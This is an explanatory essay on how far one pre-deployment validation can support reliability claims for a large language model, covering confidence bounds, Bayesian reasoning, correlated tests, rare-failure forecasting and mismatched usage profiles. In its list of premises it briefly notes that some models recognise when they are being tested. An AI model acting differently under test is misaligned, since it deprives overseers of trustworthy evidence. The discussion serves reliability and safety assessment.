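# How far one validation before deployment can vouch for a large opaque AI model

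## What a validation is and what it is asked to support

Validation means gathering evidence about whether a system is fit for a stated use, then judging its fitness from that evidence. Engineers validate flight software, and companies that deploy a large language model usually validate it too. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to write replies to requests. Often somebody tests the model once, before release, and declares it fit. People then rely on that verdict for months, in conversations the testers never saw, with a system whose inner workings nobody can read. How far they can rely on it depends first on exactly what the validators claimed.

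The usual definition of validation comes from quality management. To validate a product is to confirm, with objective evidence, that it fulfils the requirements "for a specific intended use or application". *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes this definition from the 2015 edition of ISO 9000, an international standard for quality vocabulary. By this definition, a model can be validated only for a particular purpose, not in general. The vocabulary is still being revised. ISO's *Quality management* (2026) replaced the 2015 edition in May 2026 and modified some of its definitions. That August, NIST released a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) and requested comment on how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation for AI.

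### Verification, certification and benchmark scores

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives an example that helps distinguish related terms. A company runs a customer-support assistant on a language model. The assistant reads the company's policy documents and a restricted summary of the customer's account, answers questions about bills, and can recommend that a human take over. It cannot change the account.

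Verification means checking whether the builders followed the specification. For the assistant, a verifier would check that it cannot alter accounts and that it draws only on the approved documents. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) distinguishes verification from validation by the knowledge each requires. A verifier can work from the specification, while a validator also needs to know the use, its context and the requirements of the organisation that will depend on the system. A system can therefore pass verification and fail validation. For example, if the specification doesn't cover customers who dispute two charges at once, an assistant that confuses the two charges still meets it.

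Certification is an outside body's statement that a product, or the process behind it, conforms to a standard. Its worth depends on the standard. Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, an opinion piece on safety-critical software, complained that nobody had ever shown a reliable correlation between following a model of the development process and the quality of the resulting product. That is one engineer's reading of the evidence twenty years ago, but it is still true that conforming to a process standard does not by itself show that the product is good. A company can hold a certificate for how it develops software while its assistant gives wrong advice about bills.

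A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare models. Zhao argues that a benchmark score summarises behaviour on selected tasks, while a claim about reliability concerns future service under stated conditions. The score can count as evidence for the claim only if someone shows that the tasks match the intended use or gives another good argument connecting the two. US guidance is similar. In January 2026, NIST opened a draft on automated benchmark evaluations for comment. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says that such evaluations cannot meet every objective an evaluator may have. According to the trade outlet ExecutiveGov, the draft also advises organisations not to generalise benchmark results beyond their intended scope.

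### The model and the configuration

Customers of the billing assistant use a configuration, meaning everything that together produces the output, rather than the model alone. The configuration includes the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training. The company adds a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the customer's words), sampling settings that control how much chance affects the choice of each word, a retrieval step that fetches documents, any tools the assistant may use, filters on inputs and outputs, and routing, which decides which model handles a request. An engineer can change any of these without changing the product's name, so "We validated the model" is ambiguous. Zhao's version of the claim refers to a specific version of the whole service.

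Benthall and Clark (2025), in *Validity Is What You Need*, doubt that any amount of general performance by a large model could be enough, even in principle, to validate one company's application of it. Part of their argument is arithmetic. A model that gets a single step right nine times in ten will get four steps in a row right with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that no later step corrects an earlier one. A configuration with good checks can therefore do better, while one with poor retrieval can do worse. The model's own accuracy does not give the application's accuracy in either case.

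They also argue that a model's provider can offer only general guarantees, because it trains the model on general material and has never seen the company's tariffs or its customers' disputes. The company knows these but has little insight into the model. NIST describes the same split along the supply chain. The developer understands the model and its development but is unlikely to know how resellers and end users will use it, while end users know their requirements but lack the technical insight.

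A very large AI model is opaque even to its developer. An opaque model, or black box, is one whose behaviour people can observe but cannot derive from an understanding of its inner workings. The developer holds every weight and can compute the reply to any given request by running the model, but has no shorter account, like the design of an ordinary program, from which to work out the replies to requests that nobody has run. In a billing program written by hand, a reviewer can find the lines that handle refunds and trace what they do. A language model's weights number in the billions or more, no programmer wrote them one by one, and no labelled part of them handles refunds.

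According to NIST's outline, the complexity of large models makes it hard to explain individual outputs or trace where they came from, and the training data may be unavailable or too extensive to review. Engineers often evaluate other complex technology by splitting it into units, evaluating each one and then evaluating how they fit together. This is difficult with AI models because their effects on the parts around them are hard to predict. Evaluators also generally cannot prove mathematically that a large model meets its specification, which is known as formal verification. The outline concludes that they will often have to rely on probabilistic findings. In practice, most of the evidence in a validation comes from watching what the configuration does on a sample of cases.

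### The form of the claim

In Zhao's claim for the billing assistant, the company accepts a named version of the service for billing-dispute conversations with customers whose use follows a described pattern, but only if the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of a serious failure is below 2.5%. The decision holds only within a stated validity window and stated limits on change. Zhao uses the 2.5% figure as an illustration and does not recommend it for any real deployment.

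The described pattern of use is the operational profile: the kinds of request a system meets in use, with how often each occurs. Reliability engineers need it because failure depends on use as well as on the software. Conventional software fails systematically, in the sense that a program which fails in certain circumstances will fail in them every time. As Littlewood (2005), in *Dependability Assessment of Software-based Systems*, points out, the uncertainty lies in when those circumstances will arise. For a system that meets separate requests, the probability of failure on the next one is a weighted sum over all kinds of request *x*:

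*p* = Σ *P*(*x*) × *F*(*x*)

Here *P*(*x*) is the share of requests that are of kind *x*, and *F*(*x*) is the probability that the system fails on such a request. If a program always gives the same answer to the same input, *F* is 0 or 1 for each input. A language model that picks its words partly by chance can fail on one run and succeed on the next, so *F* can be anywhere from 0 to 1.

An invented example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose the assistant fails seriously in 1% of disputes over duplicate charges and in 8% of disputes over roaming fees. If nine disputes in ten concern duplicate charges, the overall rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 8%, or 1.7%, which is under the threshold. If the two kinds are equally common, the rate for the same configuration is 4.5%. This is what Zhao means by calling reliability specific to users.

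A failure is an outcome that breaks the stated requirements of the use. In Zhao's example, the serious failures ("severity 3 or higher") might include giving materially wrong advice about a bill, disclosing private account information, and telling the customer that a dispute is resolved when it is not. An awkward phrase would not count. The validators must also define the unit they count. For the assistant, the unit is one conversation, which starts with a new dispute and ends with an adequate answer, a handover to a human, the customer giving up, or a set limit on length. The validators must state beforehand how they will score each ending. For an AI agent, a system that carries out a task through many actions of its own, the unit may be an entire mission. An agent can also fail even when its final answer looks correct, for instance by deleting something along the way that it should have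 left alone.

Validators then need a procedure, which engineers call the oracle, for deciding whether a given conversation was a failure. The oracle may be a panel of experts, a set of automatic checks or another language model acting as judge, and none of these is as reliable as the name suggests. Human raters disagree with one another. Model judges can favour an answer for its position, its length or its resemblance to their own writing. Zhao also cites Zhou and colleagues (2024), who studied three families of language models. The versions adapted to follow instructions were more often correct but also gave more plausible wrong answers, and human participants overlooked some of the errors. A lenient oracle lowers the measured failure rate without improving the service for customers. Zhao therefore wants validators to give the scoring rules and the judge a version number separate from the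 service's.

The upper confidence bound is a ceiling on the failure rate, which the validators compute from the number of failures in the test. At 95% confidence, if they repeated the whole test campaign many times with fresh samples, the bound would be at or above the true rate in at least 95% of the campaigns. In Zhao's made-up record, the assessors estimate a serious-failure rate of 1.8%, with an upper bound of 2.9%. The estimate is under the company's limit of 2.5%, but the bound is over it, so the company does not accept the assistant. The assessors have too little evidence that the true rate is within the limit, though they haven't shown that it exceeds it. More test conversations would normally bring the bound closer to the estimate, and the assessors can calculate how many they need.

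A claim of this form does not cover attackers. Ordinary customers bring whatever disputes they have, but someone who wants another person's account details will search for a phrasing that works, and those requests need not follow any operational profile. Zhao therefore separates reliability from safety and security, which need their own analyses of hazards and threats. He also describes the framework around the claim as a research agenda that nobody has yet validated as a whole. The framework is useful here because it spells out what most declarations of fitness leave unstated.

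### Finding faults and accepting a system

Much of what developers call testing is meant to find faults, not to support such a claim. Testers look for failures so that they can repair the cause, and they concentrate on places where failures are likely, such as odd inputs, hard cases and anything that broke last time. In acceptance testing, they treat the system as if it were already in service and judge whether the remaining risk is low enough. Zhao compares fault-finding to driving practice, where the instructor keeps returning to the manoeuvres the pupil does badly, and acceptance testing to the driving examination.

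Whether testing can support a decision to accept software depends on how the testers choose their cases. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997), written for suppliers to the European Space Agency, defines statistical testing as testing with cases from a random process that gives each one the probability it would have in actual use. According to the guidelines, only this kind of testing directly supports estimates of reliability, and therefore decisions on whether software is ready. A tester can depart from those probabilities and correct for it afterwards, for example by running roaming disputes ten times as often as they occur and giving each a tenth of the weight. The correction works only if the tester knows the true frequencies and has covered every part of the intended use.

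The classic evidence that a count of faults is a poor guide to reliability comes from Edward Adams, who in 1984 analysed the faults that customers had reported in nine large IBM software products. Zhao and Ladkin both put about a third of them in a class that would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation or less often. Customers could report such rare faults because many machines were running. Five thousand machines in constant use would together encounter a given 5,000-year fault about once a year. Littlewood, however, gives the share as more than 60%. Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, calls the dataset tiny but notes that it is one of the few public ones to record how much customers used the software, which IBM knew because it charged by machine usage.

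The argument holds despite the discrepancy, because it depends more on the spread between rare and frequent faults than on the exact share of rare ones. By Zhao's arithmetic, removing a hundred faults that each cause a failure once every 5,000 years lowers the failure rate by 100/5,000, or 0.02 failures a year. Removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2, ten times as much. A team could therefore fix a hundred faults and barely reduce the failures its customers see, and a program with thousands of faults can be reliable if nearly all of them are rare.

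The same reasoning applies to the requests on which a language model fails, even though the model has no faulty line of code to repair. Suppose a red team, a group whose job is to make a system misbehave, finds forty ways to get the billing assistant to misstate a balance. The company has learned something about what to fix, but it can't infer from the number of ways found how often customers will run into the problem, if at all.

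### From "it passed" to "it will behave"

Suppose the billing assistant passes, with an upper bound of 2.2%. The assessors then know that a certain number of test conversations took place and that the oracle marked few of them as serious failures. The company wants to believe that the assistant will seldom fail its customers seriously from now on. To infer this from the test results, the company needs six premises.

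1. There were enough tests. The sample was large enough that luck is an unlikely explanation for the small number of failures.
2. The tests resembled actual use. The disputes in the test came in roughly the proportions, the wording and the circumstances in which real customers bring them.
3. The later use is the one that the assessors validated. The company has not moved the assistant on to contract cancellations, say, on the strength of its results with bills.
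4. Behaviour on untested inputs follows from behaviour on tested ones. Real customers will write things that no test contained, and the assistant will treat them much as it treated the nearest test cases.
5. The model behaves the same when it recognises a test. Some models can tell that they are being tested, an ability known in the literature as evaluation awareness and more plainly as test recognition, and the premise is that this makes no difference to what the model does.
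6. Nothing relevant changes afterwards. There is no significant drift, meaning change over time in the system, its users or its surroundings that makes the earlier evidence less relevant.

The company needs all of these premises to hold at once. A huge sample does not make up for the wrong mix of disputes, and even a perfect mix helps little if the provider replaces the model the following week. Reliability engineers have worked for decades on sample sizes, operational profiles and version changes, and Zhao's framework covers all three. The fifth premise is newer. None of the ten considerations Zhao lists for modelling the reliability of anything from a coin to a language model concerns a system that detects that it is being tested.

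What the evidence supports depends on how far these premises hold. Whether validation works as a control, meaning a measure that prevents, detects or corrects a harm, is a separate question. Bank supervisors' guidance on models treats validation as a control in this risk-management sense. Judging it as one means looking at what people do with the result: whether a bad result stops a release, whether anyone notices when the validity window has closed, and whether a change to the system leads to revalidation, which means repeating all or part of the work.

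A validation can provide good evidence without protecting anyone, or protect people while providing little evidence. One company might gather excellent evidence for its billing claim but get no protection from it, because the managers had already fixed the release date and would have gone ahead whatever the result. Another might run a test so limited that it supports almost no claim about failure rates, yet discover on the first afternoon of testing that the assistant reads out other customers' balances.

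## How much testing it takes to rule out rare failures

Suppose the assessors run the billing assistant through a series of test conversations and find no serious failure. No test can give a better result, and a short calculation shows what it supports. Let *p* be the true probability of a serious failure in one conversation. If the test conversations are independent and come from the real pattern of use, the chance that *n* of them in a row go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound is the failure rate at which that chance has dropped to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

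*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For all but very small samples, this is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Meeting the company's limit of 2.5% requires 119 clean conversations, and smaller limits require many more. The last column below shows how many serious failures would occur each day if the assistant handled a million conversations a day and the true rate were as high as the bound.

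| Clean, independent conversations | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 119 | 2.49% | about 24,900 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | about 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | about 300 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | about 1 |

The last column shows upper limits, not predictions. After 10,000 clean conversations, the true rate may be zero, but the result is also compatible with up to 300 serious failures a day. A company might accept that if the failures are wrong advice about a late fee. If the model is disclosing other people's account information, the company would probably want the amount of testing in the bottom row.

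If one serious failure occurs during the test, the assessors need more conversations, 188 in total, to support the 2.5% claim. Estimating a small rate also takes more tests than showing that it is below a limit. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that estimating a rate of one in 100,000, with a standard error a tenth of that size, takes about ten million samples. By the rule above, 300,000 samples without a failure would support the claim that the rate is no higher than one in 100,000. The paper also cites OpenAI's figure that GPT-5.2-Thinking broke no rule in 99.9441% of cases on internal safety benchmarks, which equals 559 violations per million cases.

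### The odds on the next clean period

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how likely a system that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing is to run for another *t* hours without failing, which is closer to what a user would ask. They used Bayesian statistics, in which a probability is the strength of an observer's belief, and evidence updates a prior belief to a posterior one. They derived the answer in four steps.

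1. Failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate λ per hour, so the chance of *t*₀ clean hours is e^(−λ*t*₀).
2. The observer has no prior belief about λ and treats every value as equally plausible.
3. By Bayes's theorem, the posterior belief in each value of λ is proportional to the prior belief times the chance of the observed result. Scaled to add up to 1, it is *t*₀e^(−λ*t*₀).
4. For a known λ, the chance of another *t* clean hours is e^(−λ*t*). Averaging this over the posterior belief gives *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

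If an observer starts with no belief about a system and sees it run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is one half when *t* equals *t*₀. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer must first watch the system run for a billion hours without failing.

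Almost the same formula works for conversations as for hours. After 10,000 test conversations without a serious failure, there is a 50% chance that the next 10,000 will also have none. If the assistant then handles a million customer conversations a day, the chance of no serious failure on the first day is 10,000/1,010,000, or about 1%.

Littlewood and Strigini concede that their observer is unrealistic, since hardly anyone comes to a system with no prior beliefs. But they found that Bayesian and classical methods usually agree to within a factor of ten unless the observer starts with very strong beliefs. Here the two agree almost exactly, and the observer with no prior beliefs ends up 95% sure that the failure rate is below 3/*n*.

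When a test turns up a failure, developers usually repair the cause and start counting clean requests again from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes a more cautious method from 1997, in which Littlewood and David Wright kept the failure in the record and assumed that the repair had changed nothing. Starting from a uniform prior, it takes 4,602 clean requests to be 99% sure that the software will handle the next 46. With one failure on the record it takes 9,229 requests in all, and with two, 13,855. The reason to distrust the repair is that it can introduce a new fault, and nobody can say beforehand how bad that fault will be. The same worry applies to a language model retrained to stop one kind of wrong answer.

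### Why black-box testing cannot reach the highest targets

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so engineers testing one copy as a black box would wait 1.14 million years on average to see it fail once. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years, but a single failure would still leave a very uncertain estimate. Such strict requirements are reasonable in aviation. Littlewood and Strigini note that even with a catastrophic failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

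Debugging would not make the wait practical, according to Butler and Finelli's calculations from an experiment with six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.08% after the sixth. They assumed that this steep improvement would continue and calculated that the program would need 23 repairs to be good enough for the aircraft. Finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years, because by then the program would hardly ever fail. The estimates for the other five programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

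The exception is systems that receive inputs rarely but that engineers can test quickly. If a test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a day needs only 1.3 years of testing to meet the same target, and one that receives an input each month needs 16 days. Flight control doesn't qualify, because its inputs arrive ten or more times a second. A language model is closer to the exception. A customer may spend ten minutes on a billing dispute, but a test program can simulate the customer and run thousands of disputes in parallel. For a large developer, the limit on running three million test conversations is therefore money rather than time.

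The company still has to score the test conversations. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), revisiting their earlier article in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observed that faster and cheaper computers had made very long tests feasible, which shifted the doubt from the number of tests to the software that runs them and the oracle that marks the results. No panel of experts will read three million conversations, so an automatic judge has to score most of them. If the judge detects only 60% of serious failures and misses the others at random, the bound rises from 3/*n* to 5/*n*, and the company needs 199 clean conversations instead of 119. No number of tests will reveal a kind of failure that the judge never detects.

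Littlewood and Strigini also complained that other writers had credited them with a fixed limit on how low a failure probability anyone can demonstrate, often 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. They had set no fixed limit, and the actual limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available for testing.

### Tests that share their luck

All these figures are valid only if the tests are independent, meaning that once the failure rate is known, the result of one conversation doesn't help predict the result of another. Testers can easily break this condition without noticing. Suppose they write 100 billing disputes and have a language model reword each one 100 times. If the assistant fails in none of the 10,000 resulting conversations, the formula gives a bound of 0.03%. But if it handles every version of a dispute the same way, the testers have effectively run only 100 tests, and the bound is about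 3%.

The truth will usually be somewhere in between. A rough correction from survey statistics divides the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With groups of 100 and a correlation of only 0.1, the 10,000 conversations count as about 920 independent ones, and the bound is about 0.33%, about eleven times the naive figure.

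There is evidence that language models' failures do come in groups. Kim and colleagues turned school mathematics problems into templates and varied the names and numbers to make about 100,000 versions of each. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of one small OpenAI model's failures came from versions where the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. On another template, 81% of a Google model's errors came from versions where one area was 35, because it repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong. The measured failure rate could therefore be far too low or far too high, depending on how often the test set happened to include the troublesome number.

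Conversations can also depend on one another through the service around the model. Zhao lists shared users, incidents, memory, and snapshots of the retrieved documents. If the assistant retrieves an outdated tariff, it may give wrong advice in every dispute about that tariff until someone corrects the document. A test campaign that uses a single snapshot tests the document system only once, however many conversations it contains. Testers can reduce this problem by recording which conversations share a source, a script or a customer, and by counting groups instead of conversations when they are unsure whether the conversations are independent.

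### Starting with a belief about the system

Assessors also know who built a system and how, and a Bayesian calculation can combine this knowledge with the test record. Littlewood and Strigini asked how strong the prior belief would have to be. In their example, the system must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but the engineers can test it for only a thousand hours, which it passes without failure. One prior that meets the requirement gives the system a 45.8% chance of surviving a million hours before testing, and the test raises this to 50%. Another starts at 49.9%, so in both cases the assessor was almost as confident before the test as after it.

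An assessor also has to specify a prior probability for every possible failure rate, and few could defend such a detailed prior. With conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, the assessor states only what the evidence can justify. The method then finds the prior consistent with those statements that gives the least confidence in the system.

An example with the billing assistant shows how the search works. Suppose the assessor can defend only one statement, a 75% confidence that the serious-failure rate is 0.5% or lower. The least favourable prior puts this 75% at exactly 0.5%, the worst rate the statement allows. It puts the other 25% just above the 2.5% limit, where the system is unacceptable but a clean test is still as likely as possible. After *n* clean conversations, the confidence that the rate is within the limit is

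0.75 × 0.995ⁿ / (0.75 × 0.995ⁿ + 0.25 × 0.975ⁿ)

This reaches 95% at 91 conversations, 28 fewer than with no prior belief. If the assessor can defend only a rate of 1% instead of 0.5%, it takes 121 conversations, two more than with no prior belief. A belief that sounds favourable can therefore fail to reduce the testing needed, because the method assumes the least favourable case for everything the assessor left unspecified.

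This caution can greatly increase the amount of testing needed. Salako and Muhammad replaced the uniform prior in the Littlewood and Wright calculation with three statements about ranges of failure rates, all true of the uniform prior. The number of clean requests needed rose from 4,602 to between about 39,000 and 52,000, depending on the ranges and the claim. They stress that the caution is relative, because the least favourable prior changes with the claim, the statistical model and the observations. The result is also only as sound as the assessor's reasons for the initial statements.

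Salako and Zhao (2022) applied the method to cases where tests may not be independent, in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. Their model has two unknowns, the overall probability of failure and the probability that a failure is followed by another. When the second is higher than the first, failures cluster. In one example, the assessor is 75% confident that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁵, wants to claim that it is at most 10⁻⁴, and has some doubt about whether the tests are independent. As tests without failures accumulate, confidence in the claim first rises and then falls.

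Confidence falls because even a very good system should fail eventually. If it keeps passing long after a failure was due, the assessor has to take other explanations more seriously, such as that the tests are all easy in the same way or that the oracle is missing failures. If the system might have no faults at all, confidence instead rises towards a ceiling, because a perfect system would also keep passing forever. If the assessor is 70% sure that the software is perfect and has a 10% doubt that failures cluster, the ceiling is about 87.5%, however many more tests the software passes.

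Salako and Zhao think a simple shutdown system for a nuclear reactor could be free of faults, but they don't think this of self-driving software, which relies on machine learning. It would be hard to argue that a large language model could be fault-free either. The falling curve comes from a worst-case analysis, so long tests aren't necessarily bad in practice. But the curve does mean that an assessor with millions of clean results should spend some of the remaining effort checking the testing itself, for example by feeding the oracle known failures to see whether it catches them.

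### What design evidence exists for a trained model

Engineers outside software have good reasons to trust a new design before observing it for long. Littlewood and Strigini examined several of these reasons and found each weaker for software. Most are even weaker for a trained model.

One source of evidence is the record of earlier products. If a method has produced *n* successes in *n* attempts, and the observer started with no belief about its success rate, the probability that the next attempt will succeed is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If a developer's last five models all met their reliability target, the probability that the sixth will meet its target is 6/7, or about 86%. This estimate requires evidence that the five did meet the target. It also treats the new model as another draw from the same population, though the developer may have changed the size, training data and training method.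 Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that nobody had a convincing measure of how similar two software products are, and there is no agreed measure for language models either.

Engineers can often calculate a machine's reliability from the reliability of its parts, but they can't do this for an opaque model, and in general they can't formally prove its reliability either. Safety margins work for bridges and aircraft wings because a structure that holds a heavy load will also hold a lighter one. Software lacks this continuity, since a particular combination of inputs can make it fail even when no single quantity is extreme.

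The strongest design evidence is usually about what surrounds the model. The billing assistant cannot change an account because the company gave it no permission to. A reviewer can check this restriction in ordinary code, and it holds whatever the model writes. Littlewood and Strigini likewise recommended that other systems keep safety-critical functions in separate, simple parts, with surroundings designed not to depend on extreme reliability from complex software. They cited draft guidance for the British nuclear industry that assessors should never assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software.

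A second model that checks the first one's answers is weaker evidence of safety than a missing permission. If each misses one error in a hundred and their misses are independent, both will miss the same error one time in ten thousand. But in experiments, separately written programs failed together more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Two language models trained on similar text could easily miss the same errors.

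Ladkin's complaint about development processes still held in 2011, when Littlewood and Strigini found little hard data on how much the recommended practices improve reliability. An assessor will therefore have trouble justifying a strong initial belief in a trained model's reliability.

### Extrapolating to outputs too rare to see

A test normally records only whether a reply was acceptable, not the probability that the same request will produce a bad one, which can be small without being zero. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without trying to bypass their safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely reply, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. Across 10,000 sampled replies per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply.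 For the model that did best, Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, used these probabilities to predict failures that had not yet appeared. For each test request, they estimated the probability *p* that it elicits the unwanted behaviour and converted it into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*. The statistics of extreme values gives reason to expect that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls in a straight line as that score rises. They fitted this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it to predict the highest *p* among a much larger number of requests.

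To illustrate the extrapolation with invented figures, suppose the worst request in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous reply, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4, and on the straight line it keeps shrinking by a third with every further factor of ten. The worst request in 10,000 then has a chance of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. The test contained nothing close to a visible failure, but the forecast is that one will probably occur if enough people repeat the worst requests.

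The researchers checked their forecasts against sets of up to 90,000 requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. The predicted risk of the worst request was within a factor of ten of the true risk 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and these errors are the dangerous ones because they make a model look safer than it is. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been very large, though these mostly involved tiny probabilities.

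The method makes two demanding assumptions: the test requests come from the same distribution as the later ones, and the ten highest scores already lie in the part of the curve that follows the line. In most of the experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of saying the same thing. A smaller experiment with sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku also gave good forecasts. The longest extrapolation covered three orders of magnitude, while the researchers hope to forecast for billions of requests.

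Estimating such small probabilities takes many samples, but Angell and colleagues found a way to use fewer. They make an unsafe copy of the model by shifting its internal activations in a direction associated with harmful replies. The copy produces many harmful replies, and they weight each one by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the copy. If a reply is 500 times as likely from the copy as from the original, it counts as 1/500 of a reply. This technique, called importance sampling, gave results close to those of brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability near one in 10,000.

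This requires the model's weights, so a company that rents a model over the internet cannot do it alone. The method also depends on a fallible automatic judge, and the researchers tested it only on single replies from small models that do not reason before answering. In addition, each probability applies to only one exact wording of a request. Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful reply to one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but an ordinary rewording raised the chance to 19%. Angell and colleagues could still predict the worst case among unseen requests, but this was easier than predicting what new customers will ask, because the unseen requests were rewordings from the same pool as the ones they had measured.

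Kim and colleagues vary the inputs instead. Their method learns which values in a problem tend to cause errors, tests those values more often and corrects for the imbalance afterwards. In the best case it needed 156 times fewer samples than uniform testing, but most reductions were less than tenfold, and there was almost no reduction where errors were spread out. The experiments covered three fairly small models on school mathematics. For some combinations of model and template, the researchers saw no failures in a million samples, so they used the zero-failure bound, which gave an upper limit of 5.3 failures per million at their stricter confidence level of 99%.

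*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for a company without access to the weights to estimate the probability of rare failures from prompts and replies alone. The researchers start with random prompts, keep perhaps the tenth that produced the worst replies, generate similar prompts and repeat. If three rounds each keep a tenth and 30% of the replies in the last batch are bad enough to count as failures, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.03%. They got estimates from as few as 200 replies, including for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, although on those two models they looked only for excessively long replies.

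The random prompts are strings of word fragments that the researchers select with the help of another model, and using a different model for this changes the estimated probabilities. Eshra and colleagues therefore offer the figures for comparing models under fixed conditions, not as estimates of how often the behaviour will occur in use. Deployment simulation, which starts from real conversations, is much closer to actual use, but it measures rare failures less precisely.

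## Whether the tests match how the model will be used

A test measures how often a system fails on the mix of requests in the test, and customers may bring a different mix. As before, *P*(*x*) is the share of requests of kind *x* in use and *F*(*x*) the probability that the system fails on one. If *T*(*x*) is their share in the test, the measured rate differs from the rate in use by

Σ [*T*(*x*) − *P*(*x*)] × *F*(*x*)

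This difference disappears if the two mixes are the same, or if the system fails equally often on every kind of request. The danger is a system that does much worse on a kind of request that is common in use but rare in the test.

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents HIP-LLM, a method for estimating a model's reliability on a stated mix of tasks. HIP-LLM sorts tasks into kinds, estimates the success rate on each kind from test results, and weights the estimates by how often each kind occurs in use. It also uses results on one kind of task to inform the estimates for related kinds, such as coding in different programming languages. It repeats the calculation with a range of prior beliefs and reports the range of answers.

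The researchers gave four models two reading tests, among others. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and RACE-H of multiple-choice questions at high-school level. GPT-4o answered 90.9% of the BoolQ questions correctly but only 55.2% of the RACE-H questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% and 84.0%. The researchers then varied the share of RACE-H questions in the assumed use. Applying the weighted sum directly to the scores gives these failure rates:

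| Share of RACE-H questions in use | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.7% | 10.6% |
| 51.7% | 27.6% | 13.1% |
| 90% | 41.2% | 15.4% |

GPT-4o's failure rate more than triples from the top row to the bottom one, although the model is the same throughout. Sonnet's rises by less than half, because it does almost as well on RACE-H as on BoolQ. The models' ranking also depends on the mix of questions. If fewer than 3% of somebody's questions were like those in RACE-H and the rest were yes-or-no questions, GPT-4o would be slightly more reliable.

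The 55.2% may itself be a mistake. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues rank GPT-4o second of the four models on RACE-H when describing their plots, but in their table the other three all score 82% or more. Even so, the arithmetic holds for any model with uneven scores. The mixes are also invented. The middle one weights each dataset by its number of questions, and the researchers say they had no data on real use. In a simulation where they knew the true answer, weighting by dataset size instead of by the true mix moved the estimate by less than one percentage point. A wrong mix can therefore be harmless, but an assessor can't know that without estimating the failure rate for each kind of request.

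### Estimating the mix of requests

A company that already runs a service can count the requests of each kind in its log. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard way to turn such counts into ranges. If *m* of *M* logged requests are of one kind, the expected share lies between *m*/(*M* + *s*) and (*m* + *s*)/(*M* + *s*), where *s* is the weight, counted in requests, that the assessor gives to prior belief. For example, if ten of 100 logged billing disputes are about roaming and *s* is 2, the expected share of roaming disputes is between 9.8% and 11.8%. A kind of dispute that never appears in the log gets a range from zero to 2%, which is more sensible than a share of exactly zero. The range covers only doubt about the prior and excludes sampling error. For ten disputes in 100, the standard error is three percentage points.

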